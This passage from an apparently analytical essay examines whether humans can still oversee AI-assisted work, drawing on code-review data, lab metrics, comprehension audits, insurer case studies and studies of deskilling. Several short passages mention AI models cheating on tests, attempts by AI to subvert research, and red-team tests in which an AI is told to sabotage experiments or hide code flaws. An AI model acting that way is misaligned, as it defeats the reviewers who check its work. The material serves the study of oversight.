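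| | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code submitted by a typical regular contributor | 100 | 283 |
| Changes without detected AI use that another person reviewed | About 80% | About 80% |
| Human comments per line, changes without detected AI use | 100 | 46 |
| Human comments per line, changes with AI use | 100 (all changes) | 36 |
| Changes from very high-volume accounts that another person reviewed | About 50% | Below 30% |

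The share of ordinary changes that someone reviewed barely moved, but comments per line fell by more than half. A firm that tracked only the share of outputs reviewed would have missed this drop. By a rough calculation that combines a median with pooled averages, a typical contributor's code received about as many human comments as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as many lines. This suggests that reviewers have a fairly fixed amount of attention to give.

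Fewer comments per line could also be harmless, because AI tools may now catch the spelling mistakes and small bugs that people used to point out, and some of the additional code may be routine. The comparison between changes with and without AI is weak too. AI-assisted changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a review, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. AI also leaves no trace in much of the code it helps to write, so the group without detected use certainly includes some AI-assisted changes.

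The fall in review among high-volume accounts is harder to dismiss. These 42 accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk, and each merged at least 300 in a single quarter. Part of the fall reflects different repositories entering the data, since about 40% of these accounts' changes got a review in repositories that were active throughout. That share is still lower than in 2024. If laboratories increasingly let agents start other agents, more of the laboratories' own work may resemble the work of these accounts.

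### What laboratories could measure

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated AI research. The table shows five that relate to oversight and, for each, the closest equivalent that a laboratory has disclosed.

| Metric | What it would show | Closest disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Number and seniority of researchers, by team | How many people could check AI's work | Anthropic showed staffing data to an outside evaluator |
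| Researchers' use of time | Hours that people spend on review | OpenAI reports where researchers' time goes |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences what to train or release | OpenAI says high-level planning is a minimal share of agents' output |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Whether review catches errors | Anthropic estimated what an AI reviewer would have caught |
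| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much watching the systems need | Both companies have published accounts of particular incidents |

Headcount may also give little warning of a loss of oversight in AI laboratories. Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation, because the few tasks that AI can't do then delay everything else. A laboratory could therefore keep hiring until shortly before it needed far fewer researchers.

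Researchers' use of time is more relevant to oversight. Chan and colleagues suggest software that records how long people spend on each activity, with separate categories for directing an AI system and for reviewing its output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up published in November under the same main title, includes a section on how researchers spend their time. Such figures are most useful for studying oversight if they separate directing from reviewing, though they still don't show how hard someone was thinking about a change on her screen.

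For high-stakes decisions, researchers would fill in a short survey whenever the laboratory starts a large training run or releases a model. They would say whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, and how people oversaw it. OpenAI's figure on planning is a poor substitute for this survey because an agent can recommend a training run in a few words, so a small share of its output could have a large influence.

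Retrospective checks are the most informative metric but take the most work. A laboratory would take a random sample of AI-written changes and record who reviewed each one, how thoroughly, what defects turned up later and how serious they were. A rise in defects would suggest a wider oversight gap. Comparing defect rates across levels of review can mislead, however, because firms usually review risky changes more carefully. Those changes may still have more defects, which would make careful review look useless. A laboratory could avoid this problem by choosing at random which changes get a second, thorough reading.

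Anthropic has disclosed the most about how much of the work AI does. In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for laboratories to coordinate on a slower pace, the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. Citing it, Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. They point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) describes the worry that AI will go from collaborating with people to making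 the more consequential decisions itself.

Outside evaluators can see more than the public can, within limits. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was studying speed, but a similar visit could examine how AI's work is reviewed. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator's conclusions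 without seeing much of the data.

### Testing whether people understand what they approved

All these metrics can look good at a laboratory where nobody understands the code. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues therefore proposed "comprehension audits", which test people's understanding directly. An auditor picks a piece of finished work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. They have up to about ninety minutes to explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

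At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no one person has to know everything. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, and know the results well. Its members don't have to explain why the resulting AI model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If the team can't show this understanding, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can. Repeated failures would suspend the whole team's authority to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, so that they have less reason to bluff.

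The case for these audits depends on a claim by Bodkin and colleagues, who argue that the volume of AI's work will overwhelm reviewers well before the work becomes too difficult for people to judge, a problem that has long worried researchers. An engineer may be able to understand any one of a hundred changes but have time to understand only ten.

The open-source figures fit this argument but don't prove it. Comments per line fell while people could presumably still follow most of the code, but nobody measured how difficult the changes were. The two problems also call for different remedies. A firm can solve a problem of volume by slowing its agents down or hiring reviewers, provided the new people don't add just as much code, but neither remedy helps with a change that no reviewer can follow.

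Auditors would need to examine only a small sample. If a share f of a laboratory's work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 25% of a laboratory's work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance is still 58%. A single failure is therefore weak evidence of a serious problem, and auditors would have to look at how many pieces of work failed.

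The audits would also show whether a firm's staff understand its systems, which can't be seen from staffing figures. When the person who understood a system leaves, her successors would have a limited time to learn it. The suggested limit for important systems is two months. A firm that cut the twenty engineers who understood its systems would start failing audits even if it had plenty of people left, and an expanding firm could fail just as easily if its new staff approved code that none of them had studied.

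No laboratory has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months and require about 150 hours of the laboratory's staff time, not counting the work of setting up access. A large company could easily spare that time, but if everyone passed, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. Laboratories would also have to agree to let an outsider delay a release while competitors carried on.

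### Can AI reviewers make up the difference?

People may not need to understand all the code if AI can check it well enough. Software can read the logs that agents leave and also watch the agents continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Chan and colleagues compare leaving some code unread to using a programming language. Most programmers never read the machine instructions that a computer runs, because they trust the compiler, the program that translates their code. This lets them build more complex software than they otherwise could.

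Anthropic uses an AI reviewer to check proposed changes to its code before they merge. When Anthropic tested the tool on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. The checks in place at the time had failed to catch any of those bugs, so this is a substantial gain, though about two-thirds would still have got through. Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result may not carry over to code that Claude wrote, because the reviewer might miss the same kinds of mistakes that Claude makes.

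Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an additional safeguard but not a replacement for human understanding, because nobody has shown it is adequate on its own. The monitoring software is itself code that somebody has to understand. Comparing AI to compilers also has limits, because compilers rarely make mistakes and have no tendency to cheat on their tests the way some AI models have.

A laboratory could test its human and AI reviewers by telling an AI system to sabotage experiments or hide flaws in code, then counting how many attempts the reviewers catch. Chan and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming and suggest reporting the percentage caught for each type of task. An AI told to misbehave may act differently from one that does so unprompted, and a test environment never fully matches the real one. But if the AI reviewer caught nearly everything that people caught, and much that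 they missed, a laboratory could reasonably let its engineers read less code.

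## Do the people who remain actually check and override?

A firm can employ many reviewers and still get little review. Some reviewers want to check the AI's output but lack the time or authority, so their oversight is only nominal, like that of Poland's job advisers. Others could check but accept the output anyway because of automation bias. More time or authority helps the first group but does little for the second, who see no reason to check.

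Automation bias can be strong even in experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

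### Green's study of 41 oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021; final version 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some of the policies restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone. Others emphasize that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, or require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official approve every output, even if the official never changes one.

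Green found that the evidence suggests people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, because the promise of a human check gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm. He proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and then to get public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

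Green compared what the policies assume with existing research on how people use algorithms, but he did not measure how many errors officials caught under each policy. His study is therefore strong evidence that governments rely on a safeguard they haven't tested, and weaker evidence about how well it works in any particular office. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review has since become the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Green also told the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches.

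Margondai and colleagues report a 2024 analysis that pooled 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of these experiments used older and simpler AI, and their results varied widely.

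People also reject good advice. In another 2024 study, physicians using the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A firm that urged its reviewers to override more often could see more errors.

### Why people check less as AI gets better

A reviewer who behaves perfectly rationally may accept an AI system's answer even when she would do better herself. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that she will accept it if

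P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β),

where P_AI is the chance that the AI is right and P_H is the chance that she would be right if she worked the case out alone. The effort of doing so costs her λ. She gains γ from a correct decision and loses β from a wrong one.

Suppose one of the insurer's clerks decides 95% of claims correctly and the AI system decides 90% correctly. Working out a claim takes effort she values at $2. She gains $10 from a correct decision and loses $10 from a wrong one, so the last term is 2/20, or 10 percentage points. She will accept the output of any system that is right at least 85% of the time, including this one, and the error rate will double from 5% to 10%. If she gained or lost $50 instead, she would accept only a system that was right at least 93% of the time, so she would work out the claim herself.

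People are more inclined to accept a better AI system's output, and the loss of human effort can outweigh the improvement. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 field experiment in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI system read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. The same thing may have happened to the radiologists who rejected fewer of the blood clots flagged by the AI in its second year than in its first.

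Holstein and colleagues tested whether pay could change this. They asked 180 people to identify the objects in 30 distorted images with advice from an AI system. One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image themselves when the AI had low confidence. Everyone could earn at most £1.80. The third group's targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the results. The second group's flat bonus encouraged people to put earning money ahead of accuracy. Professionals have reputations and duties that the participants didn't, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

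### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that keeping reviewers checking by paying them for accuracy gets more expensive as AI improves. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a careful check takes a clerk $1 worth of effort and always catches any error. The insurer pays her a bonus whenever the final decision is correct. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises her chance of a bonus from 90% to 100%, so a $10 bonus makes checking worth $1 to her, just enough to cover her effort. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, checking raises her chance by one percentage point, so the bonus has to be $100. In general, the bonus must be at least the cost of checking divided by the AI's error rate, so it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

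At an error rate of one in a thousand, the insurer would have to pay $1,000 for each correct decision to make a check that takes $1 worth of effort worthwhile for the clerk. If a wrong decision does $5,000 of harm, each check prevents $5 of harm on average, so it is clearly worth doing, but paying for accuracy is far too expensive a way to get clerks to do it.

Spot checks don't solve the problem. If the AI errs about once in a thousand cases and a clerk approves everything without looking, an inspector who re-examines a thousand of her decisions will find about one mistake, so her record will look excellent. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking rises without limit as the AI becomes more accurate. A more elaborate rule might only slow that rise.

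The result depends on pay never falling below zero. A $1,000 fine for each missed error would give the clerk the same reason to check as a $1,000 bonus for each correct decision, and would cost the insurer almost nothing, but few people would take the job. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine if someone eventually traces the error to her. The model also leaves out professional pride. The radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial received no bonus per scan, yet they overruled the AI on most of the women it flagged as highest risk.

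### Planting known errors

In March 2026 Yin and colleagues proposed a remedy. The employer plants a small share of cases in which the AI's answer is wrong and the employer already knows the right one. Reviewers know that some cases are planted but not which ones, and they get a bonus for each planted error they correct.

If the insurer plants errors in 5% of the clerk's cases, each check has a 5% chance of earning her the bonus, so a $20 bonus is enough to cover the $1 of effort each check takes. The table compares this with paying for accuracy.

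| AI's error rate | Bonus for each correct decision | Bonus for each planted error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $20 |
| 1% | $100 | $20 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $20 |
| Average cost per case | $10 to $1,000 | $1 |

The bonus for planted errors doesn't depend on how good the AI is, because the employer decides how often to plant them. Planted errors also let the employer measure what share of errors the clerk catches, which an override rate can't show. If she catches four of every five planted errors, she probably catches a similar share of real ones, provided the two are alike. Margondai and colleagues recommend the same test for detecting rubber-stamping, and the EDPS checklist includes a version of it.

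An employer can create planted cases by altering the AI's output or by reusing its past mistakes. Airports use a similar method, adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Altered cases are easy to produce in large numbers, but they may not resemble the AI's natural mistakes. If the insurer's planted refusals are absurd, a clerk will learn to catch those and approve the rest without checking them. Past mistakes are more realistic, but a good system makes few of them. If a clerk missed a planted refusal, the insurer would also have to withdraw it before it reached a customer, and if 5% of cases were planted, clerks would spend one hour in twenty on them.

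Yin and colleagues developed the scheme mainly for data labelers, whose employers want correct labels. An employer that saves money when its reviewers miss wrong refusals has less reason to plant some to test them.

### Cigna's batch denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled this step for some cheap tests and treatments. A system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes into a batch for refusal, which a Cigna doctor signs. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

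Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Three doctors signed more than 264,000 of the refusals. Cigna allotted four minutes to a typical request for advance approval of treatment. At that pace, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna sent its monthly dashboard of doctors' output to just over 70 doctors. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

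The savings depended on leaving out the review. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would lead to about 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so refusing these claims after a full review would have lost money. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave most wrong refusals undiscovered. According to a congressional letter to Cigna that ProPublica reported on, about 80% of certain refusals of advance approval were overturned, but requests for advance approval don't go through PxDx.

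Cigna disputes this account in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*. It says PxDx is simple sorting software with no algorithms or AI, that it covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and that doctors review the claims where the codes don't match. It also says the savings go to the employers and others who pay for the health plans, that its doctors have no incentive to refuse claims, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx examines. The 94% figure doesn't show whether a doctor properly reviewed the other 6%.

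Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging that PxDx, rather than a doctor, had decided their claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies the allegation and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admits using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. Cigna's plans promise that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not interpret this to mean that an algorithm may decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". He had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He found that three of the six named patients' insurance claims had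 never gone through PxDx, and he dismissed all six patients' legal claims for unpaid benefits. *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a filing by both sides, shows that they were still gathering evidence in August 2026, with two named patients left.

#### A doctor who checked too slowly

Cigna also measured how fast its doctors handled more complicated cases. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who reviewed refusals that nurses had recommended. No AI was involved, but a reviewer of AI recommendations could face the same pressure.

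The dashboard gave each doctor a score. The reporters could reproduce most of the scores by multiplying the number of cases of each type by the minutes allotted to that type, then dividing the total by the time worked. A doctor who took six minutes over every four-minute case would score 67%. In October 2020 Cigna told Day to reach at least 70% or risk dismissal. She had been catching serious mistakes, including a file that named a baby's mother as the patient and a refusal that confused a hip with a neck. This lowered her score, because the checks took time and finding errors earned no credit. Day says she and others asked how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

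Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials. It also said the score measures the amount of work rather than its speed, and that doctors' pay does not depend on denials or handling times. In a 2019 email, however, Day's manager listed case volume as one factor in raises and bonuses.

### naviHealth's predicted lengths of stay

Cigna's doctors could disagree with a recommendation, but they would fall behind if they did. At naviHealth, employees reportedly had a target for agreeing with the company's software, nH Predict, which estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages care after a hospital stay for private Medicare plans, which mostly cover people over 65.

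The health news site STAT reported in November 2023, citing internal documents and former employees, that managers wanted patients' stays to be within 1% of the software's prediction, down from an earlier target of 3%. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average across all her patients, she could give one patient three more days only by taking three days from others. Either way, she would have to treat the prediction as correct, whatever she knew about the patient.

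A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurer, had denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits STAT's account, but the figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict or of the target.

The families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the software overrode doctors' judgment and has an error rate of 90%. That figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, and according to the lawsuit, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we would know almost nothing about whether the other 99,800 refusals were correct. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90%, though it could still be high.

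UnitedHealth replied that the software is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, which it said follow Medicare's rules and each plan's terms. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the families' claims. He let the breach of contract claims continue because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, but he did not rule on whether they had done so.

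### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

The clearest figures on whether human involvement corrects a faulty system come from a public agency, not a firm. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud by comparing claimants' reports with their employers' records. According to court records, MiDAS sometimes spread a worker's pay evenly over a whole quarter, so she appeared to have earned money in weeks when she had no work. Australia's later Robodebt scheme had a similar flaw.

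When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant questions, often to an online account she no longer used. If she did not reply within ten days, the software could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty was up to four times the amount in dispute, plus interest.

According to press accounts, the agency laid off about 400 people, roughly a third of its staff, around the time it introduced MiDAS. Unemployment was also falling as Michigan recovered from the recession, and federal funding for such agencies depends on their workload, so the software may not be the only reason for the layoffs. The remaining staff took part in about a third of the fraud findings.

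The agency later reviewed its findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The table's numbers of wrong findings are estimates based on the agency's percentages.

| | Software alone | With some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Wrong findings | About 34,000 | About 10,000 |

Findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often as those that didn't, so people may have prevented some errors. But the agency did not assign cases at random, and fraud may have been more likely in the cases that reached a person. Even if human involvement explains the whole difference, people still took part in about 10,000 false accusations. They also worked from cases and evidence that the same software had selected. Staff who trusted the agency's income figures would have seen an apparent lie when the discrepancy came only from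 averaging.

The 44% doesn't show how well a careful reviewer would have done, because "some human involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click. It does show that adding a person wasn't enough to make the process acceptable. In 2015 the agency stopped letting the software find people guilty of fraud by itself. These figures suggest that the change removed the worse of the two procedures, but the other was also bad.

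### Do output targets have the same effect?

Cigna and naviHealth were trying to save money, but a firm that wants to produce more could put reviewers under the same pressure. A slow, careful reviewer would score lower on Cigna's dashboard whether her employer wanted fewer doctors or more decisions. PxDx can be seen as a way to save money or to produce more, because it let Cigna's doctors refuse hundreds of thousands of claims that, according to former executives, the company used to pay without review. This greatly increased the number of decisions per doctor.

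There is less evidence from firms that are clearly expanding. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, reviewers gave each line of code less attention as the volume grew, without anyone setting them a target. Duolingo's memo putting speed ahead of quality probably affected how carefully staff checked new courses, but the company has published no figures on this. Amazon reportedly set a target for how many developers used AI, not for how quickly they reviewed its work. None of these cases documents a manager punishing a reviewer for being too careful, as Day says hers did.

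Targets for saving money may produce different errors from targets for producing more. A reviewer under pressure to save money has a reason to catch wrong payments but miss wrong refusals, while one under pressure to produce more has a reason to accept whatever the AI proposes, so she will miss both. Wrong payments cost the insurer money, and its accountants may notice them even if the reviewer doesn't. But wrong refusals cost the customer money, and the insurer might never find out about them under either target.

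An insurer could test this by planting errors in the work of two teams. Both teams would have the same AI system and the same time per claim, but one would have a target for savings and the other a target for claims handled. Each team's work would contain equal numbers of wrong refusals and wrong payments. If the savings team caught many of the wrong payments but few of the wrong refusals, while the other team missed both about equally often, the firm's goal would be changing which mistakes people look for as well as how hard they look.

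## Do the people who remain still understand the work?

A reviewer with enough time, real authority and a bonus for every error she catches will still miss errors if she doesn't know how to do the work herself. This expertise is a stock that practice and training fill and that departures and disuse drain. For a whole team,

experts next year = experts this year + newly trained − departures − skills lost through disuse.

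If the insurer cuts its clerks from forty to twenty, it immediately halves the number of people who understand the work. If it expands instead, all forty still understand the work at first, but they may then spend the whole week reviewing the AI system's decisions, and Bainbridge argued that people who only watch lose their skill.

Suppose all forty clerks start as experts. Each year 10% of the remaining experts leave and another 10% lose their skill, while new recruits never learn to decide claims without AI. The expanding insurer would have 32 experts after one year and about 20 after three. The staff-cutting insurer started with 20, so keeping everyone delays the fall to that number by about three years. By then the staff-cutting insurer would have about ten. The expanding insurer always has twice as many experts, but it also decides twice as many claims.

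Those rates are invented. The best evidence on real ones comes from doctors who examine the bowel and from programmers.

### Endoscopists working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

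The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had come to rely on the AI and were less motivated and focused when it was off. That would be a change of habit, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but a missed adenoma is equally harmful to the patient in either case.

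The doctors were also much busier, with the centres' total number of examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. This was mainly because Poland had suspended a national screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Either they were looking less carefully all the time, or something else had changed, such as the patients. An expanding firm would also introduce AI while increasing its workload, and this study can't separate the two effects.

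Later studies found no such decline.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 7 were inexperienced | 53, no novices |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| When they worked without AI | On days when it was off | Before it arrived and after its removal | In rooms that didn't have it |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | Did not decline over three years |

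*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the Norwegian trial, counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after losing it. The margin of error rules out a fall as steep as the Polish one, if the two measures are comparable. Inexperienced doctors found more with AI, but after losing it they did no better than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of them did very few examinations after losing AI, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

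Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect might fade once the AI is gone. Such fading can't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors, like the Polish ones, worked with and without AI during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that doctors with high detection rates kept improving without AI. The study was not randomised, and three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

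Sánchez found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors had become less skilled at working without AI. That study is a reason to test doctors without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI has made them permanently worse.

### Learning to code with AI help

People who are still learning may have more to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

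Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that programmers who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that reviewers need most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

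How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Let the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
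| Began with questions, then let the AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Asked the AI to fix or check code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who asked about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

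The trial has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants at every level of experience scored lower with AI, which suggests that senior staff also learn less about a new system when AI does the work. The assistant was a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to have a stronger effect.

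*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students who had to build a simple web game. Half had an agent that edited their code, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate code but scored much lower on questions about what that code did. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it did only slightly better than the others, even though they started from better code.

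Novices using an AI agent wrote code as accurate as experts' code, but understood it less well. A manager could not have told from the code alone which of them was able to check it.

AI does not always hinder learning. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who put in more effort of their own improved more, and that how often they asked AI for help made no difference after controlling for effort. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about a thousand school students in which an ordinary AI tutor lowered later exam scores by 17%, while a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable harm. In another trial, with 211 people, access to AI raised scores on a test taken without it.

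*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site over several years. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The elite users may use AI to practise more rather than less, but the data can't prove that. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population, because the large datasets record what people produce with AI, not what they can do without it.

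### The missing junior loop

Experts start as beginners, and beginners learn on routine work. If AI takes over that work, firms need fewer beginners, so fewer people become experts, and eventually too few are left to check the AI. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop."

Software shows why beginners are the most exposed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that AI most easily automates the work firms used to give new graduates, such as fixing bugs and writing routine code. Beginners who are still hired may also learn less from their colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, 12 of 13 accounts described no longer asking senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI had already answered. The developers still asked about business rules and system design, which may be a better use of a senior's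 time, but most thought they were learning less deeply.

The loop works slowly. Suppose the insurer loses four of its forty experts each year and hires four beginners, who need five years to learn complex claims. If it stops hiring in 2026, earlier recruits will keep qualifying until 2030, and nothing will seem wrong. From 2031, no one will replace the four experts who leave each year. Even if the insurer starts hiring again that year, the new recruits won't qualify until 2036, and by then it will have twenty fewer experts, a loss as large as the original staff cut.

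Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts who write down what they know help to train their replacements. Writing it down also has a benefit, since experienced staff can leave without passing on what they know, as happened at Ford. The danger is that a firm will treat the document as a substitute for the person. As a remedy, the same paper suggests that AI could also give beginners simulated cases to practise on. Fan describes a trial of 968 people in which participants improved a great deal at empathic conversation after practising it while AI judged their attempts. An insurer could do something similar with old claims whose correct outcome it knows.

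### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

The evidence on young workers is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found the declines mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. This fits the idea that a firm's goal matters, but the study compared occupations, not firms with different goals.

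The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. If AI is the cause, this would fit the early years of the missing junior loop, when the experts are still in place but fewer people are learning to succeed them. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at AI-adopting firms, which fits the same pattern.

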